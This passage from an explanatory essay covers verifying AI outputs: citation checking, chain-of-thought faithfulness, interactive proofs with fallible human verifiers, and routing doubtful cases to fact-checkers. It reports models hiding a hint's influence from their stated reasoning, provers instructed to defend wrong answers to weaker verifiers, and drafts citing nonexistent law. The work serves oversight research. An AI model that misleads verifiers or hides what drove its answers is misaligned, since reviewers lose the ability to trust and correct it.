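It is harder to check whether a passage supports a claim. One tool for this is an entailment model, a small language model that estimates whether one statement follows from another. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested one on AI answers in which people had marked the errors. Used alone, it gave claims that contained an error a median support score of 0.986, almost as high as the 0.995 it gave claims in error-free answers.

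It did much better when code combined many of its verdicts in a graph that linked claims to evidence. It then found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for a large language model, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But it treated paraphrases as unsupported. In one set, it flagged 96% of the faulty summaries and 92% of the correct ones. A structuring model should therefore word its claims as closely as possible to the passages it quotes.

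Relevance is the hardest to verify because it depends on the rest of the case, and for now it remains a matter of judgement. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, give the example of an application that requires both residency and employment. A mistake about residency can reverse the decision if the applicant has a job, but not if the applicant is unemployed, because the application then fails either way. They trained a model to predict whether a change to one piece of evidence could change the decision. It was right 68.28% of the time, which beat six alternatives but is far too low for the model to serve as a gate. Their cases also came with explicit rules for combining the conditions, which most reviews lack.

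### How often citations support their claims

Most measurements of AI citations concern deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes a source that doesn't exist from a real source that doesn't support the claim. A program can catch most nonexistent sources by looking up their addresses. For sources that don't support the claim, the paper cites an evaluation in which the share of accurate citations ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. *From Fluent to Verifiable* cites another evaluation, DeepTRACE, which found lower accuracy, from 40% to 80% across systems.

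In a record with forty citations, 94% accuracy means two or three don't support their claims, and 78% means about nine don't. OpenAI's Deep Research dates from February 2025, and current systems may well do better. But even at 99% accuracy, a record of that length would have a one in three chance of containing at least one bad citation.

The percentages also depend on the judge. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) treats the reliability of such measurements as a separate question. In *Beyond fabrication*, a second AI judge assessed a sample of the agents' papers. It ranked the agents' makers in the same order as the official judge but passed twice as many papers. Comparisons between systems may therefore be more trustworthy than any single accuracy figure.

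### Organising compared with interpreting

The case for a structuring model assumes that models organise material better than they interpret it. Karp and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence for this. They entered three models in the 2025 examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on public procurement disputes. To prepare, they tested how well the models could extract facts from 101 earlier cases, such as filing dates, fees paid and whether a representative had authorisation. In the written examination, each model drafted a judgment on a new case. The official examiners marked the drafts, with a pass mark of 50, and the researchers also had another model, GPT-4o, mark them.

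| Model | Yes/no facts correct, % | Other facts correct, % | Examiners' mark (of 100) | GPT-4o's mark (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.6 | 98.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 97.0 | 97.5 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 92.5 | 96.4 | 8 | 85 |

All three models scored zero for their use of legal provisions, although they could search past rulings and the human candidates could not. GPT-4.1 confused the content of an offer with its supporting documents, so it argued about an issue that was not part of the case. Its draft looked so professional that even the examiners at first thought it was sound. When GPT-4o graded the drafts, it gave every one 28 out of 30 for legal provisions, even though it had been given the correct legal analysis.

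The comparison is imperfect because extracting a date is much easier than writing a judgment, and the drafts also lost marks for matters of form, such as missing signatures. There was only one written case. The models are well over a year old, so their marks are weak evidence of whether current models would pass. A model's accuracy at extracting facts is probably still a poor guide to how well it applies them. The result also shows a limit of good organisation, because some of the drafts cited articles of law that don't exist, even though the system had drawn up a structured record of every allegation and told the models to reason only from the provisions and facts in it.

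Vink and colleagues asked what professionals want to hand over to AI. They gave hour-long guided demonstrations of their system to four people, who worked in consulting, product development, law and immunology. The participants were willing to delegate finding, organising and summarising material, but not professional judgement. The product executive wanted from AI "a lot of remembering, but not a lot of thinking".

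They also distinguished the role of a piece of evidence from how much it should count. The lawyer considered which court issued a ruling and how recent it was, and the immunologist checked whether a paper had passed peer review. A structuring model can record these properties without deciding how much they should count.

The four interviews about preferences reveal a drawback of delegating, though they can't show that models organise material well. The consultant said they came to understand documents by sorting them. A reviewer who receives a finished record may know the log less well than one who built the record herself, and be slower to notice problems with it.

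### Why a stated rationale is not a record

If the record included a field for the structuring model to explain why it chose each entry, nothing would guarantee that the explanation matched the computation behind the choice, because a model writes explanations in the same way as any other text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that people confuse several properties of written reasoning. Visible reasoning may not be faithful, and even faithful reasoning may not help a monitor catch errors.

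In one experiment, Li and colleagues added a sentence to factual questions saying that an expert endorsed a particular wrong answer. A DeepSeek model switched to the endorsed answer on 48 questions it had answered correctly without this hint. The model's written reasoning mentioned the expert in 73% of the cases they checked for such mentions. In the rest, the reasoning gave no sign of the hint, and even a mention doesn't show how much the hint mattered. The researchers tried seven ways of locating the hint's effect inside the model and all failed, so they leave open whether the reasoning was faithful.

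A rationale can also persuade a judge who has everything needed to reject it. In another experiment, a jury of three models assessed analyses of security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. For one model's analyses, the jury's verdicts were exactly right 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. Across the analyses of three models, the jury rejected only 4 of 34 incorrect ones. Human experts with the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so some consistent judgement was possible.

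A citation has the same limitation as a rationale, because a model can cite a relevant passage without having used it. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, proposes a test that changes what the model sees. Let S_no be its score without any evidence, S_oracle its score when it receives only the relevant passages, and S_c its score under ordinary conditions, with those passages inside a long document or among search results. The share of the possible benefit that the model actually gains is

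(S_c − S_no) / (S_oracle − S_no).

Suppose two models both score 0.60 under ordinary conditions and 0.90 with the relevant passages alone. If the first scores 0.10 without evidence, it gains 0.50 out of a possible 0.80, or about 63%. If the second scores 0.50 without evidence, it gains 0.10 out of a possible 0.40, or 25%, and most of its correct answers don't depend on the documents. The measure describes behaviour over many questions and doesn't identify the cause of a single answer. To test a single answer, a reviewer can remove entries 2,317 and 3,940 from the log and ask the model again whether the customer counts match. If the answer is still yes, it did not depend on those entries.

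The record is safer without a field for the model's reasons. If a reason matters, it can go in as a claim with its own evidence. Li and colleagues suggest labelling every link in a chain of claims and evidence as supported, unsupported or assumed, and stating how to test each assumed link. Finding a customer count from before the job started would test the assumption in the migration entry.

### What the record leaves out

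All of these checks start from something that is in the record. None of them can reveal that entry 1,088, where the transfer job dropped 212 customers, is absent. A more capable interpreter can't reveal it either, and Kumar and colleagues give a precise reason, which they adapt from work by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby on how machines keep a system under control. Let w be the full source, h(w) the part or version of it that the judge sees, and a(y, w) whether an output y is acceptable given that source. What the judge sees is adequate if, for any two sources w and w′,

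h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every output y.

Two sources should look identical to the judge only if they deserve the same verdict. Compare the real log with an imaginary one in which the job converted every name successfully. Both can produce the record in the table above, but the agent's statement that nothing went missing is true only of the imaginary log. A judge who sees only the record must give the same verdict on both logs, and will be wrong about one of them.

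Kumar and colleagues tested how much less accurate AI judges are without the source document. They gave three judges 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it does not flag. Guessing would score 50%. The three judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The worst judge with the document beat the best judge without it by about 19 points.

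In one of their examples, an assistant looked up the cost of adding a second floor to a house and wrongly answered that its passages did not say. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range per square foot. A reviewer who reads "not found" in an evidence record is in the same position as the judge without the passages.

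Acting on complaints from a judge with incomplete information can do further damage. In another experiment, the judge did not see the instructions that a piece of writing had to follow. After models revised their work in response to the judge's complaints, the share of requirements they met fell from 84% to 70%. Models told only to revise met 87%. A reviewer who sends work back based on a partial record could likewise make it worse.

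An evidence record has to leave out most of the source to be useful, and Kumar and colleagues found that this need not make a judge miss many more errors. For 166 answers, they showed the judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which came to 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it saw the whole source. But false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, and the test missed the target they had set in advance.

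This is encouraging for short records, but it comes from a single run with one judge, and a small model rather than a person decided which complaints matched a marked error. More generally, only 32 of the 81 predictions that Kumar and colleagues tested met their targets, so the contrast between judges with and without the source deserves more trust than the exact figures. The method of selecting evidence also matters. Searching for sentences similar to a claim works well for checking what the agent said, but it would probably miss entry 1,088. That entry might read "cannot convert string in row 88,412", which doesn't resemble any claim about missing customers.

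The form of the evidence also matters. The graph of claims and evidence had worked well when fixed code read it, but when a language model received the same graph as text, it found 97.9% of the errors and raised 5.5 times as many false alarms as with the full source. Having the judge restate the source before judging lowered its accuracy on summaries from 70.0% to 66.5%. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint was simpler and worked better. It cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer and lowered recall by half a point.

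For a model interpreter, then, a good record consists of numbered original passages rather than a diagram in words or a retelling. It can also afford to be generous. Hiding the true source among as many as ten irrelevant documents cost the judge only 2 to 5 points of recall, so a structuring model that is unsure about a passage should include it. (Human readers may cope less well with a long record.)

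### Defences against omission

The easiest defence is to make some fields compulsory. In the migration entry, the model had to state where it searched for counter-evidence, and it gave entries 2,317 to 3,940. From that range, a reviewer can ask about the 2,316 earlier entries, where the loss happened. Fixed code can log which entries the model opened, so she can check the range without relying on the model's account. But a model can open entry 1,088 and still fail to infer that a problem with names means a lost customer. Compulsory fields also cover only the gaps that somebody thought of in advance. Vink and colleagues, whose record has a place for rebuttals, leave helping analysts find missing evidence to future work.

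Another defence is for the reviewer to read a random sample of the raw log. This works well when the omissions are spread out. If the model has left out 300 retries among 4,000 entries, a sample of 20 has a 79% chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 100 is almost certain to. But a sample of 100 has only a 2.5% chance of including a single decisive entry such as entry 1,088, and she would have to read 3,800 entries to raise that chance to 95%. If she reads 100 entries and finds no omissions, she can be 95% confident only that the model missed fewer than about 3% of all entries, or roughly 120. Sampling only warnings and error messages improves her odds. If there are 200 of these and entry 1,088 is among them, reading 100 gives her a 50% chance of finding it, but this method depends on problems having been correctly labelled in the log.

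A second extractor that doesn't see the first one's record can catch entries the first one missed. If each misses 10% of the relevant entries and their misses are independent, only 1% will be missed by both. The benefit is smaller if they tend to miss the same entries, just as voting helps less when the voters share errors.

The overlap between the two records also gives an estimate of how many relevant entries both models missed, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one model finds 40 relevant entries, the other finds 36, and 30 appear in both records. The second model has found 30 of the first one's 40, or 75%. If it finds 75% of all relevant entries, the total is 36 / 0.75 = 48. The two records together contain 46, so about two are missing.

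The estimate assumes that the models search independently and that every relevant entry is equally easy to find. Two copies of one model given the same instructions will tend to overlook the same entries, which makes the estimate too low. It helps to give the second model a different task, such as listing every point at which the job could have lost a customer. But if both models mistake entry 1,088 for a harmless formatting problem, neither will record it, and the estimate will not alert the reviewer to it.

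## When many small checks are safer than one large check

Even with a complete record, the migration reviewer has to decide how much of it to verify. She could check everything in one long sitting, which in principle misses nothing but gives her many chances to make mistakes as she tires. Or she could check a few small pieces and infer the rest. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied when a few small checks justify accepting a claim that nobody has verified in full.

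### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The prover answers questions, some of which the verifier picks at random. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985.

A colour-blind man has two pens that look the same to him. His friend says that one is red and the other green. He puts the pens behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. She will be right every time if the colours differ, but otherwise she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right five times running is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Five correct answers therefore give him good evidence of a difference he can't see, without his having to trust her.

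Every interactive proof needs two properties, soundness and completeness. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false claim with at most a small, stated probability (3% for the pens), whatever the prover does. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim with a high, stated probability (100% for the pens) when the prover defends it honestly.

The classical results apply to computations that somebody can write out in full. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies tasks that also depend on human judgement, such as deciding whether every passage of a long contract is correct. No efficient method with a single prover works for all of these tasks. If the result depends on every judgement, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore concentrate on robust tasks, in which a small share of wrong answers can't change the result. A wrong result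 then requires many wrong answers, so a small random sample of the answers will probably include a wrong one.

If a wrong result requires more than 5% of the answers to be wrong, a random sample of 20 answers has a 64% chance of including a wrong one, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. These chances don't depend on the size of the whole task. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on robust computations that used up to 67 million answers from a small image classifier. The verifier typically looked up about 76 answers, which reduced the chance of accepting a wrong result to about one in a trillion. Before each question, it also restored the prover to an earlier saved state, so that the prover could not fit its answer to the previous questions. A reviewer can do something similar by putting each question to a fresh copy of the model.

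Both papers take the human's answers as the standard of correctness, as does *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). It shows that two competing provers can reduce the human judgement needed to a constant amount. It leaves open the question of errors in that judgement, and a reviewer with 4,000 log entries will make some errors.

### Allowing for the reviewer's mistakes

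In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) cast a fallible person as the verifier and a language model as the prover. In their main example, the model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before asking the model anything, the organiser lists everything that must hold: each session fits the availability of its speakers and room, and no two sessions that share a speaker or room overlap. In each round she draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and joins a panel at 10:15, she will find the conflict when she draws the requirement it violates, whatever the model says.

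Three numbers describe a round:

- q is the highest chance that a correctly executed check passes a false claim. If the list has J requirements and at least one is broken, a random draw hits a broken one with probability at least 1/J, so q = 1 − 1/J.
- c is the lowest chance that the human executes the check correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that an honest model, defending a true claim, answers adequately, which means truthfully and with enough material for the check to pass.

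A false claim fails a round if the check exposes the problem and the reviewer carries the check out correctly. That happens with probability at least c(1 − q), so the claim passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). This bound assumes the worst case, in which every check she botches lets the false claim through. It does not depend on a, because it has to hold even if the model lies.

### The acceptance rule and its two guarantees

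The reviewer first chooses δ, the highest chance she will tolerate of accepting a false claim. She keeps a running evidence value that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1 / (1 − c(1 − q)), so checks that a false claim would rarely pass count for more. She accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, which is 20 if δ is 0.05. She rejects it as soon as a check fails, or if she runs out of time before the value reaches the threshold. She may ask for clarification, but the answers don't change the value.

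Under the soundness theorem of Zhang and colleagues, the reviewer accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the model does. The proof treats the evidence value as a gambler's money. Suppose the claim is false and each check passes with probability at most 0.9. A pass multiplies the money by 1/0.9 and a failure takes all of it, so on average the gambler never gains. If she starts with £1 and plays only such games, her chance of reaching £20 is at most one in twenty, since otherwise she would finish with more than £1 on average. This holds even if she chooses when to stop as she goes along, so the reviewer can look at the evidence value after every check without weakening the guarantee.

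The completeness theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the reviewer accepts a true claim. If K passes are enough to reach the threshold, the bound is the product of a × c over K rounds. The proof considers a run in which every round so far has gone right. Whatever happened in those rounds, the next one goes right with probability at least a × c, so the probabilities multiply even if the rounds are not independent. The actual probability may be higher, because a reviewer who botches a check on a true claim may still pass it.

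The probability that a claim is true depends on its evidence value and on what share of the claims that reach her are false, so an evidence value of 20 doesn't mean the claim is 95% likely to be true. Suppose she accepts 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones. About 95% of the claims she accepts are true if half of those that reach her are false, but only about 67% are true if nine in ten are false.

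The guarantee also covers only one review of one fixed claim. An agent whose work she rejects can revise it and resubmit it. If each review has the full 5% chance of letting a false claim through and the reviews are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty false submissions will get through.

### Counting the checks

Suppose the reviewer can check each of the ten migration requirements against the databases and gets each check right at least 98% of the time. The model always answers adequately (a = 1), and she sets δ at 0.05. A false claim is hardest to catch when it breaks only one requirement. If she draws requirements at random, q is then 0.9, and a false claim passes each check with probability at most 1 − 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.902. Twenty-nine passes bring the evidence value to just under the required 20, so she needs 30.

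| How she checks | Checks | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the ten requirements | 30 | 4.5% | 55% |
| All ten requirements, once each | 10 | 2% | 82% |
| Random checks, if a false claim fails half of all possible checks | 5 | 3.5% | 90% |

Checking requirements at random works badly here. If a checker makes 30 random draws from a list of ten requirements, she checks each one three times on average but still has a 4% chance of never drawing the broken one. She also has 30 chances to reject a true claim by mistake. If she instead goes through the list once, she is certain to check the broken requirement, and she accepts the false claim only if she makes a mistake on that check, which happens at most 2% of the time.

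The last row differs because errors are spread out. If any false claim would fail half of all possible checks, each pass nearly doubles the evidence and five are enough. As a rule of thumb for δ = 0.05, the number of random checks she needs is 3 divided by the share of checks that a false claim fails. Sampling from a list therefore takes less work than checking every item only if every false claim fails at least about three items. Chen and colleagues require this robustness. They suggest creating it through redundancy, such as by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, though this doesn't help when the people make the same error.

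Long lists make the problem worse. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a schedule with ten sessions produces 100 requirements. With c = 0.9 and a random draw in every round, the organiser needs 332 rounds. If she spends four rounds in five following up whatever looks suspicious, she needs 1,663, because only the random draws have a known chance of catching a conflict. With time for only 20 rounds, she would reject every schedule, good or bad.

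In the invented migration, it would take about 17,000 successful lookups of random customers from the old database to rule out a loss of 212 in 1.2 million. A single query comparing all the customer numbers would find the loss at once.

Every additional check makes it harder for both false and true claims to get through. The tolerance for false claims therefore sets a minimum number of checks, and the tolerance for rejecting true ones sets a maximum. If the reviewer wants to accept at least 80% of true claims and each check is 98% accurate, she can use at most 11 checks. If a false claim fails half of all checks, any number from 5 to 11 works. If it fails only one in ten, she needs at least 30 randomly drawn checks, so no number satisfies both conditions.

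Under this rule, a single slip is enough to reject a sound migration, so in practice she would probably look again first. Suppose she repeats each failed check once and passes it if the second attempt succeeds. If her slips are independent, a true claim then fails any one check at most 0.04% of the time and passes all 30 with probability 99%. The repeat also gives her another chance to pass a broken requirement by mistake, but requiring 30 passes still keeps false acceptance below 5%. Repeating failed checks is therefore worthwhile, although it won't help if she has misunderstood the requirement.

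### One exact check against five weaker ones

A well-designed check can spread an error that sits in a single place. Suppose a model has multiplied two matrices, A and B, each a grid of 20 by 20 numbers, and claims that the product is C. The reviewer could redo the multiplication and compare all 400 entries. Alternatively, she could use a test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977:

1. Pick a random column t of twenty zeros and ones.
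2. Multiply B by t, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by t and compare the two answers.

If C is right, the answers always agree. If C is wrong anywhere, they differ for at least half of all possible columns t. To see why, suppose the entry of C in row j and column k is wrong. Switching the kth number in t from 0 to 1, with the others fixed, changes the gap between the two answers in row j, so the gap can't be zero both times. One wrong entry in 400 therefore gives q = 1/2. If she checked single entries at random instead, q would be 399/400 and she would need about 1,200 passes.

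Zhang and colleagues compare five of these tests with one complete multiplication, allowing the reviewer the same total effort for each. They aim to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones.

| Design | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One complete multiplication | 0.062 | 0.938 |
| Five random tests | 0.033 | 0.911 |

A complete multiplication would catch every error if the checker did it perfectly, but she gets it right only 93.8% of the time and may accept a false claim the other 6.2%. Each random test misses half of all false claims, but five together miss few enough. The small tests have to be easy, though, because to meet both targets she must execute each one correctly about 98.9% of the time, whereas 95% would be enough for the single large check.

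Zhang and colleagues base these reliabilities on an assumption. They give each task a cognitive load, meaning how much a person must read and keep in mind, and set c at 0.995 × e^(−load/3.4). They assume a load of 0.20 for the complete multiplication and between 0.010 and 0.014 for each small test. If the complete multiplication's load were 0.10 instead, its bounds would be 0.034 and 0.966, and it would meet both targets. The five tests together take 11,700 arithmetic operations, a quarter fewer than the 15,600 for the complete multiplication, but their total assumed load is 70% lower. Load need not follow the number of operations, but nobody has measured either one in people doing these tasks. The example proves that several weak checks can beat an exact one, but it doesn't show how often they do.

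### Simulations with models in both roles

The available experiments replace the human with a second model. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one model, the prover, answer a multiple-choice question and support its answer with three to five separate subclaims. A second, usually weaker model, the verifier, accepted the case, rejected it or challenged the subclaim it selected as most doubtful. The relevant answers are those that the verifier accepted and the prover never changed.

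Zhang and colleagues sort these runs by whether the prover's initial answer was right. The runs cover the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted unchanged, % | Right answers accepted unchanged, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 14.9 | 66.9 |
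| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 4.4 | 54.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 32.1 | 25.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9 | 73.5 |

A third pair on GPQA Diamond, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a small Gemini verifier, produced only eight wrong answers, too few to draw conclusions from. On the harder questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged what it partly understood and accepted what it could not evaluate. If that is right, a reviewer's failure to find errors in unfamiliar material is very little evidence that the material is correct.

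Zhang and colleagues also told the prover the correct answer to each GPQA question and instructed it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these defences. When they also told the prover that its verifier was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 9.1%, though chance could explain the difference.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. For Sonnet with Haiku on GPQA, Sedoc and colleagues reported that 84.2% of accepted answers were right, against 93.5% in the later paper, which also counted far fewer answers as accepted. A simpler method also did well. When they asked Sonnet each question eight times and kept only the unanimous answers, 91.5% of those were right, though this took eight model calls per question instead of about three. The two methods made partly different mistakes, and answers that both approved were right 96.3% of the time.

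These results don't test the theorems, because the verifier model improvised its challenges and stopped when it judged that it had issued enough, so there was no known q and no threshold. They do suggest that responding well to challenges is a useful sign that an answer is correct when the verifier is competent in the subject.

### Whether anyone can justify the numbers

The theorems take q, c and a as given. Overestimating q lets more false claims through. Suppose the reviewer believes that a false claim would fail half of all checks, but it would really fail one in ten. If she accepts a claim after five passes, she accepts a false one up to 60% of the time instead of 3.5%. Overestimating c, her own accuracy, mostly makes her reject more true claims. If q is right but c is 0.86 instead of 0.98, her guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim falls from 90% to 47%, while she still accepts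 a false one at most 6% of the time.

No one has measured c for reviews like these. The nearest evidence comes from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), in which 125 students checked solutions to school maths problems, each four to seven steps long. The students located the faulty step 66.1% of the time with plain text and 85.2% with a diagram of the steps. Nine of each student's ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have judged 90% of them correctly, more than any group did. The paper also reports the same test statistic for three different outcomes, which looks like a copying error, so the comparison between formats needs some caution.

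Comparing two row counts is easier than checking a whole solution, and 98% may be realistic for that. But the theorems require c to hold after any exchange with the model, not just on average, and that includes exchanges in which every answer is accurate but arranged to confuse. Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment that would give people the same claims and the same total time in three conditions: one large check, small checks on evidence already indexed for them, and small checks on evidence they have to request. The indexed condition is close to an evidence record, so the experiment would show whether the record helps by itself or whether people also need to question the model.

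The hardest number to justify is q. In the schedule example, it comes from a complete list and fixed records, and in the matrix example, it comes from algebra. For formal proofs, a proof checker can supply it. The migration has fixed records, but its list may be incomplete. If the only checks for missing records compare the two later row counts, the true q is 1, and a reviewer who assumed 0.9 would see the evidence value for a false claim rise to 20.

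Even in mathematics, many wrong answers get through small checks. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) used a computer algebra system to test the equations in a model's working as the model wrote them. The tests found a violation in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. In the rest, either the mistake was in a form the program could not test, or the equations were all true but the model had misread the problem or started from a false premise. Repeating the same tests would not expose these mistakes.

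Judgements about ordinary text have no complete list of steps and no fixed answer for each step. In Ought's film-review experiment, the judges disagreed with each other and tended to believe whatever they read. For example, they accepted that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. But the subclaims showed only that the film was political and that the reviewer was pleased it was spreading.

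An organisation could try to estimate q by planting errors. If reviewers catch all of 60 planted errors, it can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of errors like those. This is a useful measure of the check and the person combined, but it is an average over errors that somebody thought to plant, and a model under pressure to get its work approved may produce other kinds. The deliberately wrong defences above have the same limit, since they covered only two ways of deceiving a verifier.

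The reviewer can therefore use the counting rule where she has records the model can't alter and a list of conditions that no false claim can fully meet. She has neither for deciding whether the 300 retries point to a failing disk. Checking any number of individual retries to confirm they happened would leave the evidence value for that question at 1.

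## What the human is shown and which cases reach them

The reviewer's accuracy on each check, c, depends on what she sees while she checks, though the counting rule treats it as fixed. She may find two row counts more convincing if they appear beside a note from the structuring model reading "no records lost". She also doesn't have time for every case, and her accuracy matters only for the ones that reach her. So whoever designs the review has to decide what to show her and which cases to send her. A study from Google DeepMind tested both decisions together.

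### Sending the doubtful cases to people

For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers then trained a model, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, to check the sentences in five steps:

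1. Split the sentence into its separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for material that supports or contradicts each claim.
3. Select the most relevant quotations, which a program matches word for word against the search results.
4. Explain whether each claim is accurate, citing the quotations.
5. Give a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

A structuring model splits, searches and quotes, while explaining and giving verdicts count as interpretation. The output always had the same layout, so the researchers could show people some parts and hide others.

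The model checked every sentence 50 times. Its final verdict was the most common one among the runs with a valid format, and its confidence was the share of those runs that agreed. If 20 out of 33 valid runs called a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. Verdicts with higher confidence were more accurate on average, so cases can be routed by confidence, with the model's verdict accepted above some threshold and people checking the rest.

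Across all sentences, the model was right 87.7% of the time. People recruited online, working without its help, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. With the threshold at 0.62, people received 280 sentences, or about 15%. On these, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote of unaided people 71.3%. Using people's verdicts on these 280 sentences and the model's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

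The gain from routing is the share of cases that people receive, multiplied by how much more accurate they are than the model on those cases. Here that is 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points. Sending people more cases helps only if they are also more accurate than the model on the extra cases. In this study, overall accuracy was highest with the threshold at about 0.62, and the combined system beat the model alone only at thresholds below about 0.74.

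Routing by confidence can raise average performance and still let many mistakes through a gate. The model got about 236 sentences wrong, and only about 111 of those were among the 280 that went to people. The other 125 or so had high confidence, so more than half of the model's mistakes went unreviewed. In the migration, the matching row counts would make a model confident that no customer record went missing, so routing by confidence would not send that requirement to the reviewer.

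### Evidence without a verdict

To find out what people should see, Jain and colleagues split raters into ten groups, each with about 72 active raters. One group worked without help. A second saw the model's searches and their results, and a third also saw the selected quotations. Six groups saw various combinations of the model's reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw two full analyses supporting opposite verdicts. Everyone who had help also saw a warning that the help could be misleading.

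The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 doubtful sentences for three of the groups.

| What raters saw | All sentences, % | Model's verdict right, % | Model's verdict wrong, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. The 71.3% for individual raters matches the earlier majority-vote figure only by coincidence.)

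Over-reliance means following an AI's wrong suggestion when one's own judgement would have been better. Raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts over-relied heavily. When the model was wrong, they did about 16 points worse than people with no help. Adding the model's confidence did not fix this, and neither did a bonus for accurate ratings as large as the raters' hourly pay. Quotations without reasoning or verdicts helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Search results alone made little difference, and the opposing analyses didn't help either, perhaps because they were so long that people ignored them.

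This is the most direct test so far of separating the organising of evidence from its interpretation. The groups received material from the same model about the same sentences, so the comparison isolates the effect of passing on the model's interpretation. The model was unreliable on these sentences, but its selection of evidence was still useful. This fits what Khan and colleagues found with model judges.

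The evidence of over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations raise accuracy. The overall gain from quotations had a p-value of 0.023, but this was one of nine comparisons with the unaided group. If no form of help had any effect, nine independent comparisons would still have about a 19% chance of producing at least one p-value that low. Quotations alone did significantly better than only two of the other eight forms of help.

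The study also provides little evidence about relying on a weak structuring model, which might select evidence badly. In its "wrong" cases, the model's verdict was wrong, but the quotations may still have been accurate and relevant. Raters could search the web themselves, so they might find what the model had missed. Every form of help made raters slower, and quotations slowed them more than several of the other forms, possibly because people followed the links.

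### How practice changed the result

To get enough ratings for a majority vote, the researchers ran the quotation condition again with 264 people. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which brought the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the model alone and 89.3% with unaided people. This headline result probably overstates the benefit of quotations. People from the earlier rounds could take part again, so some had practised, and the researchers had chosen the threshold using the same sentences.

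A third round supports this suspicion. Unaided raters had improved from 67.3% to 74.1% on the doubtful sentences by then. Seeing quotations no longer gave raters a significant advantage, and seeing the full analysis with verdicts and confidence lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. Routing still helped practised raters, but the combined system was almost equally accurate with unaided people (90.3%) and with people who saw quotations (90.5%).

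One explanation is that practised raters had learned to find good evidence themselves. A database engineer would also get better at reading migration logs, but even with practice she couldn't read 4,000 entries in a few minutes. Help with finding evidence may therefore stay useful to her for longer than it does to someone checking a single sentence, though nobody has tested this.

### A test across several kinds of task

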